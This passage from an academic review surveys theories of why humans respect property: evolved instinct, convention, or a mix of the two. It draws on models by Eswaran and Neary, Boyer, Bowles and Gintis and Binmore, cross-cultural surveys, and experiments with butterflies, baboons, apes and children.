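| No work, no advantage | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
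| No work, but holding helps | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Holder hunted for it | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 54% |

The hunter cares more, fights harder and keeps more than half. Eswaran and Neary write that a mere possessor will also put in more effort than his challenger, but their equations for that version imply that he puts in less, because he needs less effort to hold on. The possessor's physical advantage would let him keep 67 per cent even if both cared equally, so his stronger attachment adds only about three percentage points.

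Unlike the hawk–dove game, the model has only one stable outcome. As long as holding a thing never makes it harder to keep, selection cannot lead to the opposite rule, under which newcomers take everything. Eswaran and Neary conclude that respect for owners is "no mere convention". They also connect the gap between *v*₁ and *v*₂ to the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, had already modelled that effect as respect for property without courts.

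The result depends on people being able to read each other's keenness. If they couldn't, a feeling that departed from true fitness value wouldn't affect the rival, and selection would leave both numbers at 1. Eswaran and Neary defend the assumption with Darwin's observation that faces betray emotions, and with the psychologist Paul Ekman's finding that fewer than a quarter of his subjects could deliberately produce expressions such as anger and fear. In an earlier draft, Eswaran and Neary (2011) consider an interloper who fakes a fierce attachment. Selection might then favour better detection, followed by better faking, and they don't try to predict where that would end.

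The argument about work also assumes that one feeling governs both hunting and defending. If selection could set the two separately, hunters would work efficiently without special attachment to the catch, and the gap in the third case would disappear unless holding the hare gave an advantage. Eswaran and Neary show that the gap returns if hunting effort also helps to secure the catch, or if fitness depends on the square root of consumption instead of its logarithm.

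The model has a bigger gap as an account of property. The interloper still values the hare at 0.65, and nothing in the model stops him from taking all of it, with almost no effort, while the hunter is asleep. The model can explain why a woman would fight to keep her bicycle and why a thief might let go first, but not why fifty people leave it alone while she is inside the shop. Eswaran and Neary do cite experiments in which people gave more to a recipient who had earned the money, which suggests some regard for other people's claims. But their model explains why owners resist, and that regard would need another source.

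Eswaran and Neary also read two American court cases as signs of the evolved feeling about property. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court gave the fox to Pierson because he was the first to possess it. Eswaran and Neary's account reverses the two men's roles. In *Swift v. Gifford*, one ship's crew harpooned a whale and another brought it in. The court favoured the first crew, which Eswaran and Neary take as a reward for labour. But the judge relied on a custom among whalers, so this case fits the convention view at least as well.

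### Boyer's two mental systems

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer's theory does cover the passer-by. In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2022), he argues that intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two mental systems working together, neither specific to ownership. One, which many other species also have, deals with competition for resources. It tracks how closely each individual is connected with a thing, for instance who has been around it, defended it or altered it. The other deals with cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing, joint work and trade.

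On this account, the first system registers that the bicycle is closely connected with the woman in the shop. The second treats her as a possible partner, someone it is better to be on good terms with than to compete with, so the passer-by feels that he should leave her bicycle alone. People should feel less of this respect towards those outside the group they cooperate with. Boyer also applies the theory to cases that a simple instinct for ownership would handle badly, such as a seat on a bus, a place in a queue and the claims of squatters. On a bus, for example, people feel that a passenger has some right to her seat but know that she doesn't own it.

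*Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* appeared with 31 commentaries. In one of them, *Ownership and willingness to compete for resources*, Friedman (2023) calls the theory a major advance but doubts that ownership intuitions follow people's readiness to compete. A hungry person will compete hard for food, yet people don't think that hunger makes the food his, and they accept that someone can own a thing she dislikes. Suppose Beth sees Anna trying to catch a butterfly and catches it first. Most people think Beth owns it, but they have no particular reason to think she wants it more than Anna does.

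Friedman also worries that keeping track of everyone's readiness to fight over every object would take too much mental work. It is much easier to judge once that Beth owns a piece of land and then assume that she owns what is on it, including things she has never noticed and would happily give away. He suggests that people may instead use principles about ownership, such as "whoever made it owns it". These principles can conflict, which would explain the half-claims of squatters and passengers without Boyer's two systems.

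André, Fitouchi and Baumard (2023), in *Reciprocal contracts*, argue that the moral side of ownership comes from reciprocal contracts rather than competition for things. This brings the psychology closer to Hume, since leaving your things alone becomes one half of an exchange. Other commentators objected that Boyer underrates learning and institutions, ignores possessions that people treat as parts of themselves, and doesn't explain how children come to respect other people's property. Boyer (2023), in *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences*, says this psychology helps to produce social norms of property. He had already rejected the view that intuitions about ownership simply come from norms people absorb, because it doesn't explain why people have these norms.

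### Punishing cheats at one's own expense

In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that humans evolved a disposition to cooperate and to punish people who don't, even when the punishers can't expect to recover what they lose by punishing. They call this strong reciprocity. For example, a strong reciprocator might tackle a bicycle thief, risking injury over a bicycle that isn't his. The disposition is a social preference because strong reciprocators care how others behave for its own sake.

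Bowles and Gintis developed this theory because they think repeated play sustains cooperation among self-interested people only in small groups. In a group of two, a player who stops cooperating punishes only the cheater. But if twenty people take turns guarding a common store of food, a member who stops guarding because someone else fell asleep also harms eighteen people who did nothing wrong, and they may mistake his reaction for more cheating.

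Mistakes make this much worse. If each person accidentally fails in his duty 5 per cent of the time, a pair has a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in any round, but a group of twenty has a 64 per cent chance. If everyone in the larger group stopped cooperating after the first failure, cooperation would have about a one in eight chance of lasting two rounds. More forgiving strategies last longer, but they also let cheats get away with more. Members may also disagree about what happened, since one saw the guard asleep and another heard that he was ill. The folk theorem doesn't show how a large group with poor information would find a cooperative equilibrium, or return to it after a misunderstanding. People are also least likely to be around for the next round when they need each other most, as in a famine or a war.

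Punishing only the cheat, by beating or shunning him, avoids harming the innocent. But the punisher takes on the effort and risk while everybody benefits, so self-interested members will leave the punishing to someone else. Bowles and Gintis argue that competition between groups explains how selection could favour people who punish anyway.

Take any trait that costs the person who has it *c* in surviving offspring and gives the group *b* in total, shared equally among its members. Within each group the trait declines, because people without it get the same benefit and pay nothing. It can still spread overall if groups with more of it grow fast enough. The condition is

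*F* > *c*/*b*,

where *F* is the share of all the variation in the trait that lies between groups. *F* is 0 when every group has the same proportion of people with the trait, and 1 when each group consists entirely of one type.

Suppose there are two groups of 100, people normally have 2 surviving offspring, *c* is 0.2 and *b* is 1. In one group 80 people have the trait, and in the other 20 do. In the first group, people with the trait have 2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.6 offspring and the others have 2.8. In the second, the figures are 2.0 and 2.2. The trait falls from 80 to 79 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 19 per cent in the second. But the first group grows faster, so the trait rises from 50 to 52 per cent across both groups. *F* is 0.36, above the threshold of 0.2. If the groups had started with 60 and 40 people with the trait, *F* would have been only 0.04 and the trait would have fallen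 to 48 per cent.

The condition is hard to meet because people marry and move between groups, which makes the groups more alike. Bowles's estimate of *F* for hunter-gatherers, from genetic data, is about 0.08, so the benefit would have to be more than twelve times the cost. Bowles and Gintis give two reasons why it might have been. War made cooperation very valuable, because cooperative groups could take territory from less cooperative ones, and they estimate that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths in the foraging populations for which they had evidence. Customs such as food sharing also reduced the cost by narrowing the gap in number of offspring between generous and selfish people.

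Punishment has a further advantage over ordinary generosity. A generous person gives something up every time, but a punisher does so only when somebody cheats, and few people cheat where punishers are common. If the loss in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.02, so would the threshold for *F*. But punishment is hard to get started, because a lone punisher among nineteen cheats would lose a great deal and achieve little. In the model that Bowles and Gintis developed with the anthropologist Robert Boyd, punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and act only if enough others signal too, so they share the losses and run less risk.

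How well this describes the human past depends on ancient rates of war and migration, which nobody can measure directly. In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues described earlier, competition between groups did not reliably sustain cooperation without repeated play, which suggests that Bowles and Gintis have at most part of the explanation. Their theory also doesn't explain why people would enforce property rather than some other rule. Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so a group might punish thieves or people who refuse to share. Its members would need some other reason to side with the owner, such as an instinct about possession or a convention.

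### Haidt on moral intuition

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues more broadly in "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001) that moral judgements usually begin with a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, and that people then look for reasons to support it, much as a lawyer argues for a client. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception, and suffer no harm. Many people condemned them, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and then insisted that the act was wrong even though they couldn't explain why. On this view, a passer-by feels that stealing a bicycle is wrong without working out what would happen to society if everyone did it.

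Haidt thinks that evolution prepared people to have certain moral intuitions and that cultures develop them differently. His early lists of moral foundations included care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but not property. In a commentary on Boyer, he and Mohammad Atari proposed that ownership is probably another foundation.

However, the speed of a judgement is weak evidence that it is innate. A British driver feels alarmed at once on the wrong side of the road, even though keeping left is a learned rule. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated Haidt's study in 2015, many participants didn't believe that the siblings would escape harm, so they may have had better reasons for their judgements than Haidt allowed. His theory helps nativists by showing how a moral feeling could guide people who never calculate, but they still need separate evidence that the feeling about property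 isn't learned.

### Whether an evolved feeling is just another solution to a game

The main objection to nativism is that it may be compatible with the game-theoretic view. Stake traces the property instinct to a stable strategy, and in Eswaran and Neary's model natural selection produces people's valuations as an equilibrium. Someone who prefers the convention view can therefore argue that the instinct is only the way humans implement the solution to a game, and that agents with a different history could reach the same solution by calculation or by trial and error.

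Nativists can accept all of this about the past and still hold that the feeling now works independently of the payoffs, as the taste for sugar does. Eswaran and Neary give the example of digger wasps, which stock burrows with prey. When two wasps dispute a burrow, each seems to fight in proportion to the prey she brought herself, although the winner gets everything in it. Biologists disagree about how to interpret such cases, but people do something similar when they spend more on recovering a stolen bicycle than it would cost to replace. An agent that responded only to present payoffs would not try to recover the bicycle, unless it had a reputation to protect. It would also take someone else's bicycle whenever that was safe and profitable.

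In their 2011 draft, Eswaran and Neary add that theft provokes a visceral and often violent reaction, which they think is unlikely if theft merely breaches a norm. That inference is hasty, since people also get furious with queue-jumpers, and Sugden's theory explains how resentment can develop around a convention. But the two sides make different predictions about a society that enforced the mirror-image rule. Sugden would expect moral feeling to attach to that rule, while Eswaran and Neary would expect the owner to still feel robbed and the government to spend more on enforcement than if it sided with possessors.

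## The view that evolved minds and shared conventions work together

Children everywhere learn to talk, but which language they learn depends on the people around them. Property may work the same way. Natural selection could have given humans the ability to learn and care about ownership rules, while each society supplies the rules themselves. Many theorists accept some version of this view, but they disagree about how much comes from evolution and how much from society.

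### Binmore on fairness

According to the folk theorem, people who meet repeatedly can sustain many different arrangements, so a group needs some way of settling on one. The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that the sense of fairness evolved for this purpose. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) gives everyday examples, such as deciding who goes through a door first or how much each person takes of a popular dish, which people usually do without noticing that there is anything to decide.

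Binmore thinks all working fairness norms share an underlying structure, which resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know which position in it they would occupy. They would have a reason to care how the poorest live, because they might be among them.

Binmore traces this way of thinking to food sharing. Vampire bats die if they go about sixty hours without blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for an unrelated roostmate that has helped it before. Suppose two human foragers face a similar risk. Each day one of them, chosen at random, finds 8 units of food and the other finds nothing. The benefit each gets is the square root of the amount eaten. If they don't share, each gets an average benefit of 1.41 a day. If they share equally, each gets 2, so before they know who will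 find the food, both prefer to share.

Whoever is lucky today would gain 0.83 by keeping everything. But if that ended the sharing for good, she would lose an average of 0.59 on every later day. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium if the chance of another day together is at least 59 per cent.

These foragers only have to imagine being lucky or unlucky themselves, but Rawls's thought experiment requires people to imagine being somebody else. Binmore guesses that this ability came from family life, where people already gave weight to their relatives' interests, and that people later came to treat outsiders as honorary relatives. He accepts that his method is speculative.

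In Binmore's theory, when no outside authority enforces the result, a fair division gives each person a gain proportional to their weight, a number that represents how much their gains count. If two people with equal weights can gain 12 between them, they get 6 each. If one has twice the weight of the other, that person gets 8 and the other gets 4. People learn these weights from their culture by copying those they admire, so the weights differ between societies and reflect who has power. But Binmore expects some regularities. For example, he thinks people everywhere will consider it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share than someone of low status, though how much smaller will depend on the society.

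On this account, people use fairness only to select an equilibrium, and they stick to it out of self-interest. Binmore writes that foragers hoard food secretly if they think they can get away with it, and that they mostly comply because others would punish them if they didn't. Most punishments are tiny, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away. In some foraging societies, he writes, a woman may grab part of a man's food if the group agrees that he has more than his share. Ownership would then protect only what other people think is fair for someone to keep.

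Sugden, who responded to Binmore's lecture, doubts that people need anything so elaborate. At a crossroads, he gives way to the driver who got there first because he has learned that other drivers do the same. He thinks a driver who pushes in is being unfair, but he doesn't have to imagine a bargain between them to think so. Binmore replied that he also believes norms develop gradually through culture, but that Rawls had identified something real about how fairness norms work. Sugden's simpler account seems sufficient for easy property cases, since a passer-by can see that the bicycle belongs to someone else without weighing anybody's needs. Binmore's theory has more to add when people disagree about how much one person should be allowed to keep.

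### DeScioli and Kurzban on choosing sides

A thief often has to deal with bystanders as well as the owner. In *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013), the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argue that moral judgement evolved to help bystanders choose sides.

Suppose the owner of a bicycle and a man who has taken it are quarrelling in front of nine people. If the bystanders support their friends, they might split five to four, which makes the quarrel six against five, and everyone risks getting hurt. If they all support the stronger man, the quarrel is ten against one and ends quickly, but he learns that he can take whatever he likes. They can avoid both problems by all opposing whoever did the worse thing. The quarrel is still ten against one, but someone else may win the next one, because the outcome depends on what people did and not on who they are.

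DeScioli (2016) argues in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* that people evolved to judge actions, announce the verdict and side against the wrongdoer, sometimes even when the wrongdoer is a friend. The rules they judge by are conventions. Bystanders to a quarrel over food might side against opposite people depending on whether they used a rule against stealing or a rule against refusing to share, but either rule would put them all on the same side if everyone used it. People also argue for rules that suit them. In a 2014 experiment by DeScioli and colleagues, one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. That player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

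DeScioli supports the theory with evidence that people judge actions separately from their results. In one study, people said they would be more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. But they judged the two killings equally wrong. If moral judgement had evolved mainly to help relatives, we would expect people to judge killing the brother less harshly.

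This theory explains why a witness would side with the owner in a dispute over a bicycle that isn't the witness's own, which Eswaran and Neary's model does not. Like Bowles and Gintis's theory, it doesn't explain why the rule should favour owners. DeScioli also accepts that moral side-taking is only one equilibrium, so a group may settle some quarrels by rank or friendship. An owner without rank or friends would then get no help.

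### Baumard and colleagues on choosing partners

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that humans evolved a sense of fairness because their ancestors competed to be chosen as partners to work with.

Suppose two equally skilled people can catch 10 fish together but only 3 each alone, and everyone is free to change partners. Someone who offers her partner 4 fish will lose him to anyone who offers 5, and will end up alone with 3. Someone who offers 6 will keep her partner, but gives away one more fish than she needs to. Selection would therefore favour people who find equal shares right when contributions are equal, and who think a more skilful or hard-working partner deserves more. People end up behaving as if they had bargained and signed a contract.

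Biology supplies more of the content of morality in this theory than in DeScioli and Kurzban's, where bystanders can coordinate on any rule, because partners will leave if the terms are bad. Societies can still differ in what they count as a contribution and what they think each person already has a right to. The theory implies that a person who takes other people's things will soon have nobody to work with. André and colleagues later relied on this reasoning in their reply to Boyer, where they claimed that respect for ownership is one side of an exchange.

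The psychologist Felix Warneken supports the general approach but argues in *From partner choice to equity* (2013) that it has a gap, because human fairness characteristically sets merit aside to help people in need. Someone too ill to fish has little to offer a partner, so under the theory others also have less reason to respect his belongings.

### Henrich on minds that learn norms

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others think culture changed the human mind. They argue that genes and culture evolved together, each altering the conditions for the other. Milk is the standard example. Once some peoples kept cattle, adults who could digest milk had more surviving children, and the genes for digesting it spread.

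Henrich thinks norms had a similar effect on human psychology. Groups punished people who broke local rules and avoided them as partners. The rules varied from place to place and changed too quickly for genes to encode them, so selection favoured people who were good at working out the local rules and came to care about following them. Sripada and Stich propose an inborn mechanism for both the learning and the motivation, and Henrich's theory explains how it could have evolved.

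In a comment published with Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse's *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Gintis writes that the result, as he and Bowles had argued, is people who enjoy playing by the rules, feel ashamed when they break them, and will punish others even at a loss to themselves. He thinks weapons helped to bring this about. Once any man could kill any other who was asleep, physical strength no longer secured a leader's position, and a group could punish offenders at little risk to itself.

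Biology makes people ready to learn and internalise norms, and local history determines nearly all of the content of those norms. A child brought up under the mirror-image rule should therefore come to feel that it is right, as Sugden also expects. No known society has that rule, which supporters of this view can explain by saying that groups with wasteful rules either lost out to groups with better ones or copied them.

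Curry and colleagues doubt that one general ability to learn norms is enough. They expect to find several inborn adaptations for different kinds of cooperation, including one for property. If they are right, a child should learn to respect possession more easily than the opposite rule. The two rules should be about equally easy to learn if norms come almost entirely from general learning.

### Wilson on "mine" and "yours"

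Bart Wilson, whose laboratory work suggested to him that property rules grow out of moral knowledge, argues in *The Property Species* (2020) that only humans have property. In his view, no other animal can think of a thing as "mine" or "yours", although he told the podcast Free Thoughts that a dog will defend the toy in its mouth and that an animal may back away from another's possession to avoid a beating. Every language has a way to say "this is mine", and he thinks nobody can break the idea of "mine" down into simpler ones.

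Wilson links this idea to tools, which the young have to learn to use from others. Someone who makes a tool sees the new object as the product of her own work. Wilson thinks people first applied "mine" to movable things, and some groups later extended it to land. The word fits ideas badly, because someone who passes on an idea still has it.

On this theory, biology supplies the capacity for abstract thought, and custom supplies the rest. Wilson compares property with polite conversation. Nobody could list all the rules of conversation, but everyone notices a bore and can then state the rule he is breaking. In the same way, people state a rule of property when somebody violates their shared sense of what is right. Wilson thinks economists who explain property by its costs and benefits miss most of this background, which people need to interpret those costs and benefits.

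While an owner stands next to her bicycle, someone who thinks "that is hers" may behave exactly like someone who only fears a fight. The idea of "hers" makes a difference once she goes indoors and no longer possesses the bicycle. But a thief also knows whose bicycle it is, so understanding ownership is different from respecting it. Wilson relies on the moral custom to explain why people respect it.

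### A rule that people praise almost everywhere

Curry and colleagues tested a theory that deliberately covers both instincts and institutions. They define morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used biology and game theory to identify seven. One is respect for prior possession, which they take from hawk–dove models. They predicted that people in every society would approve of all seven.

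They took a standard sample of 60 societies from an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material by someone who had lived there for over a year and knew the language. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and two of the researchers read them all. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The readers marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

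The readers recorded 962 moral judgements, and 961 were favourable. Respect for property had the most favourable paragraphs, 218, and appeared in 54 of the 60 societies. The single unfavourable judgement came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. The readers found nothing for or against respecting property in the other six societies, whose records may have been thinner.

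Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies, including the original 60, by counting words with a computer. Their list for property included "ownership", "first come first served" and "bandit". They used the paragraphs that people had already read to estimate which word counts indicated a moral value, then applied the estimates to the whole archive. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found approval.

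| Behaviour | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, computer | All 256, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting possession | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Being brave | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |

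Respect for possession comes first in the first column and fifth in the last. The fall probably reflects the method more than the other 196 societies. In the original 60, the computer found all the other behaviours more often than human readers had, but found respect for possession slightly less often. It also counted generosity as a form of bravery, which the readers had not. False positives were common. For family, the computer correctly identified 110 of 138 paragraphs but wrongly picked out another 469. The first study's figures are better, though even there property's lead over family, group and reciprocity was not statistically significant.

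Both studies also leave open how much the rule covers. In the first, the phrase "property rights" alone counted as approval, and a rule against theft counted even if it protected only members of the group. Alfano and colleagues found several societies that admired certain thefts. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and on the Pacific island of Wogeo people laughed when their young men robbed another village's gardens. Alfano and colleagues think that in such cases admiration for courage outweighed respect for property. But the victims in these examples were outsiders, so the rule may never have protected them.

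Even a perfect survey could not decide between instinct and convention, because either could explain why people everywhere praise respect for possession. A nativist would say that they share an instinct. Someone who prefers the convention view would say that every society has to prevent fights over things, and that possession is the most obvious way to settle them. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment on the first study, complains that its theory makes no specific claims about what is innate and what people learn. Alfano and colleagues say openly that the theory allows for inborn feelings, inherited customs or institutions, much as people can eat with many different utensils. The findings do count against the idea that attitudes to property vary without limit, and they make it less likely that the choice of rule is arbitrary, as it would be if bystanders needed only to agree.

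### Whether the motives outlast the incentives

Bloom also notes that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right or duty. If so, the need to cooperate cannot by itself explain why humans have such notions, and other agents might cooperate without them. The theories differ on how much human motives add to cooperation.

Binmore gives innate values the smallest role, since he relies on other people to notice and punish cheating. *Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) suggests that conscience may be partly a defence against punishment by third parties. A person who felt uneasy about doing anything others would condemn would stay out of trouble. The unease might persist when he thought he was alone, because he could be mistaken. But a defence against punishment would not need to stop him from taking a large gain that was obviously safe, and DeScioli notes that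 people often behave selfishly in ways they consider immoral.

Some evidence suggests that moral feeling follows local incentives. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to judge a wrong less harshly if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. But these were judgements of other people's conduct, and someone who is lenient about a distant theft may still refuse to steal.

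Baumard and colleagues give moral motives a larger role than Binmore does. A person who cheats only when it seems safe will sometimes miscalculate, and partners remember, so the surest way to seem fair may be to be fair. Henrich and Gintis give motives the largest role, because they think people internalise norms and will give up real gains to follow them. If Binmore is right, an agent with no human feelings would leave the bicycle alone whenever a human would, provided that others could watch and punish it equally well. If Henrich and Gintis are right, the agent would take the bicycle once nobody was around, while many humans would still leave it.

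## Whether respect for possession appears without teaching

If respect for possession is innate, children should show it before anyone teaches them, and in much the same form everywhere. Closely related animals might show it too. If it is a learned convention, its timing and form should depend on what nearby adults do. On the mixed views, children should pick up ownership rules early and easily, but the rules should differ from place to place.

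Evidence from animals needs more careful interpretation, because natural selection can establish a convention such as the bourgeois rule just as learning can. To tell the two views apart, researchers must find out whether owners win simply because they are owners or because they are stronger or more motivated.

The behaviour an experiment measures also matters. Defending your own things requires no regard for anyone else's. Backing away from something another individual is holding may only be a way to avoid a fight. Respect for property, as defined here, means leaving a thing alone when its owner isn't holding it, and few of the animal studies have tested that.

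### Butterflies and birds

In the summer of 1976, the biologist Nick Davies watched speckled wood butterflies in a wood near Oxford. The males perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. When another male comes down from the treetops, the two make a short spiral flight together and the intruder leaves. Davies described his experiment with them in an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*. He netted owners, and each time a newcomer settled in the empty patch and began to defend it. When he released the original owner, the newcomer won every time, even if he had been there for only a minute or two and the old owner had held the patch for hours. To check whether captivity had weakened the owners, Davies released some into empty patches, which they quickly reoccupied.

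This looked like the bourgeois rule, with males switching roles as soon as their circumstances changed. Davies also slipped a second male into an occupied patch, so that both behaved as owners. Those contests lasted ten times as long on average, according to a passage by Gintis that Econlib (2013) quotes. Theorists treated the butterflies as a natural example of ownership settling disputes regardless of fighting ability.

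Later work has undermined that reading. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe field observations of the same species in which a returning owner usually won his patch back. Other biologists suggested that Davies's newcomers won because they had warmed up in the sun while the owners cooled down in the net. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested two populations and rejected both body temperature and arbitrary residency as explanations. Their results suggested that more aggressive males tend to become residents, and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

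Motivation also affects who wins. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer in contests over it and won more often. Davies had marked his butterflies with coloured spots, which may also have affected the outcomes, and he regretted never checking whether they did. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* reports a later experiment in which speckled wood males with a red mark beat males with a green one more often than not.

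Davies told Sridhar that he had accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly. He now thinks the intruders he studied gave up because a patch wasn't worth much of a fight. Patches became vacant so often that most males eventually got one, and contests last longer where patches are scarce.

Birds seem to care more about a place the longer they have held it. When the biologist John Krebs removed great tits from their territories and released them later, they had more trouble evicting replacements that had been there longer. Male red-winged blackbirds kept away for a week could defeat replacements that had held the territory for two or three days, but not those that had held it for six or seven. A convention alone would not explain why the number of days matters. It would matter if owners fight harder for a place they know and have invested in, as nativists such as Eswaran and Neary would expect.

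### Baboons that hold back

Hans Kummer, Walter Götz and Walter Angst reported in 1974 that male hamadryas baboons respect one another's females. They let one male form a bond with a female who was new to both males, while the other watched from a cage. When they let the second male in, he didn't fight for her. When they later reversed the roles with a different female, the former owner also held back. Two males who met a new female at the same time did fight. Because each male held back when the other had the female, it is hard to explain the restraint by one male being stronger.

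But in 1980 Christian Bachmann and Kummer found that a rival was more likely to attack if the female showed little preference for her partner. Males apparently considered how strong the bond was as well as who had formed it.

Respect for possession had clearer limits when the object was food. In a 1985 experiment that Econlib also covers through Gintis, Sigg and Falett gave a can of food to a low-ranking baboon while a higher-ranking one watched from the next cage. After five minutes they let the watcher in. Males never took the can from other males within the half hour allowed. Dominant males took it from females two thirds of the time, and dominant females took it from other females half the time, mostly when they were at least three ranks apart. The baboons showed less restraint when the holder was less able to fight back.

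Respect for possession may also depend on how socially close the animals are. In a 2025 German Primate Center study, wild Guinea baboons took pieces of one another's meat without conflict almost only within their closest social units. Stealing and scavenging became more common as ties weakened, Discover Wildlife reports. This fits the idea in Boyer's *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* that individuals show more respect to those they cooperate with, although tolerating a partner who takes meat is closer to sharing than to ownership.

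### Food that its owner cannot reach

In the baboon experiments, the owner was present and could resist. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020), in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, removed the risk of a fight by putting two apes in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each ape used a stick to push two wrapped food pellets along transparent tubes until they fell onto trays that either ape could pull in. One ape's pellets were wrapped in red and the other's in blue, to help the apes keep track of whose were whose. In some trials, both apes could reach the trays at once. In others, a barrier blocked one ape's access for 45 seconds, so the other could take everything.

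The researchers tested 14 pairs of chimpanzees or bonobos at Leipzig zoo, then 14 pairs of four-year-olds from a German city, who worked a similar apparatus for gummy bears. The table shows the share of retrieved items that went to the individual who had worked for them, and how often one member of a pair took all four items while the other was blocked.

| | Own items, both free | Own items, one blocked | Took all four, one blocked |
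|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobos | 42% | 49% | 85% of trials |
| Chimpanzees | 54% | 50% | 95% of trials |
| Four-year-olds | 93% | 94% | 4% of trials |

An ape that took all four items got two of its own and two of its partner's, so the 50 per cent figures mostly reflect apes emptying the trays. The children's rates were 3.6 and 3.9 standard deviations above chance, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Children took something of their partner's in 32 of 224 trials, and in 18 of those they handed it back. The experimenters had avoided words like "yours", but about 60 per cent of the children's relevant remarks while collecting their sweets were about ownership, and almost none were about fairness.

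The children and apes weren't tested under quite the same conditions. The children shared a room, so a child who took too much faced an immediate objection, while a closed door separated the apes. Because the blocked child was watching, the experiment tests respect for a present owner who can't reach her things, not an absent one. It is still strong evidence that any respect apes have for possession falls short of respect for property. The apes could see the food move along the tubes, but their partner's work made no difference to what they took.

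Kanngiesser and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that other primates have a notion of ownership beyond physical possession. Dominant long-tailed macaques leave a subordinate's food container alone if it can be carried, but will take one that is fixed in place. Other species seem to guard or hide things rather than rely on others to leave them alone. The pied wagtails Davies studied repeatedly fly back from feeding elsewhere to chase intruders off their territories. Jays hide food and may move it if another bird has been watching. Scent marks come closest to an exception, since they can keep intruders out while the owner is away. But an intruder that smells a fresh mark may just be avoiding a fight with an animal that will soon be back.

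So similarities between humans and other species are good evidence that possessive feelings and caution around a possessor evolved, but poor evidence that the common ancestors of humans and apes had an innate motive to leave unguarded things alone. If humans have such an innate motive, it probably evolved after the two lines separated.

### When children claim things and when they speak up for others

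Children claim things before they respect other people's claims. In a 1982 study that Econlib also cites from Gintis, Bakeman and Brownlee watched 11 toddlers aged one to two and 13 preschoolers aged about three and a half at a day care centre. Toddlers tried to take things from each other 11.7 times an hour, and preschoolers 5.4 times. At both ages, a child was more likely to succeed in taking a toy if he was dominant or had played with it in the previous minute.

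The two age groups differed in how the holder reacted. A toddler's resistance depended mainly on which child was dominant, while a preschooler's depended mainly on whether the other child had just had the toy, as if the holder accepted that child's claim to it. Bakeman and Brownlee concluded that toddlers use possession to support their own claims but don't yet grant the same right to others. The study included only 24 children, and the two groups may have differed in ways other than age.

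Children's protests on someone else's behalf are better evidence of a norm than protests over their own things, because they have nothing of their own at stake. Federico Rossano, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello tested this in 2011 with two- and three-year-olds. An actor took for himself, or tried to throw away, an object that belonged to him, to the child or to another person. Children of both ages often protested when the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more when it belonged to the other person than when it belonged to the actor.

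That gap of about a year is some evidence against a simple instinct to respect ownership, but it doesn't rule one out, since some innate traits develop late. The gap also gives children time to learn. By the age of three, a child in a German or American home has heard thousands of remarks about whose cup is whose, has had to give back other children's toys, and has seen what happens when she doesn't. *Young Children's Understanding of Social Norms and Social Institutions* presents ownership as one of the first complex institutions that children understand. A general ability to learn norms, together with ordinary family life, might be enough to produce the three-year-old's protest.

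Babies have had less time to learn about possession, but evidence from them is hard to interpret. They can't say that something is "hers", so researchers infer what they understand from how they react to scenes of giving and taking. Tatone (2023), in a commentary on Boyer, argues that a simpler concept of possession would support the same inferences. A baby can notice that a person has a thing without thinking that the person has any right to it.

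### How much children differ between societies

If teaching matters, children raised in different ways should respect ownership to different degrees. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) tested 152 children aged five to seven from four societies in Germany, Kenya and Namibia. They gave each child one side of an apparatus and marked the items with colours. When the child's partner was present, most children took only their own things. When the partner was absent, some children in every society left the partner's things alone, but the strength of this respect varied considerably between societies.

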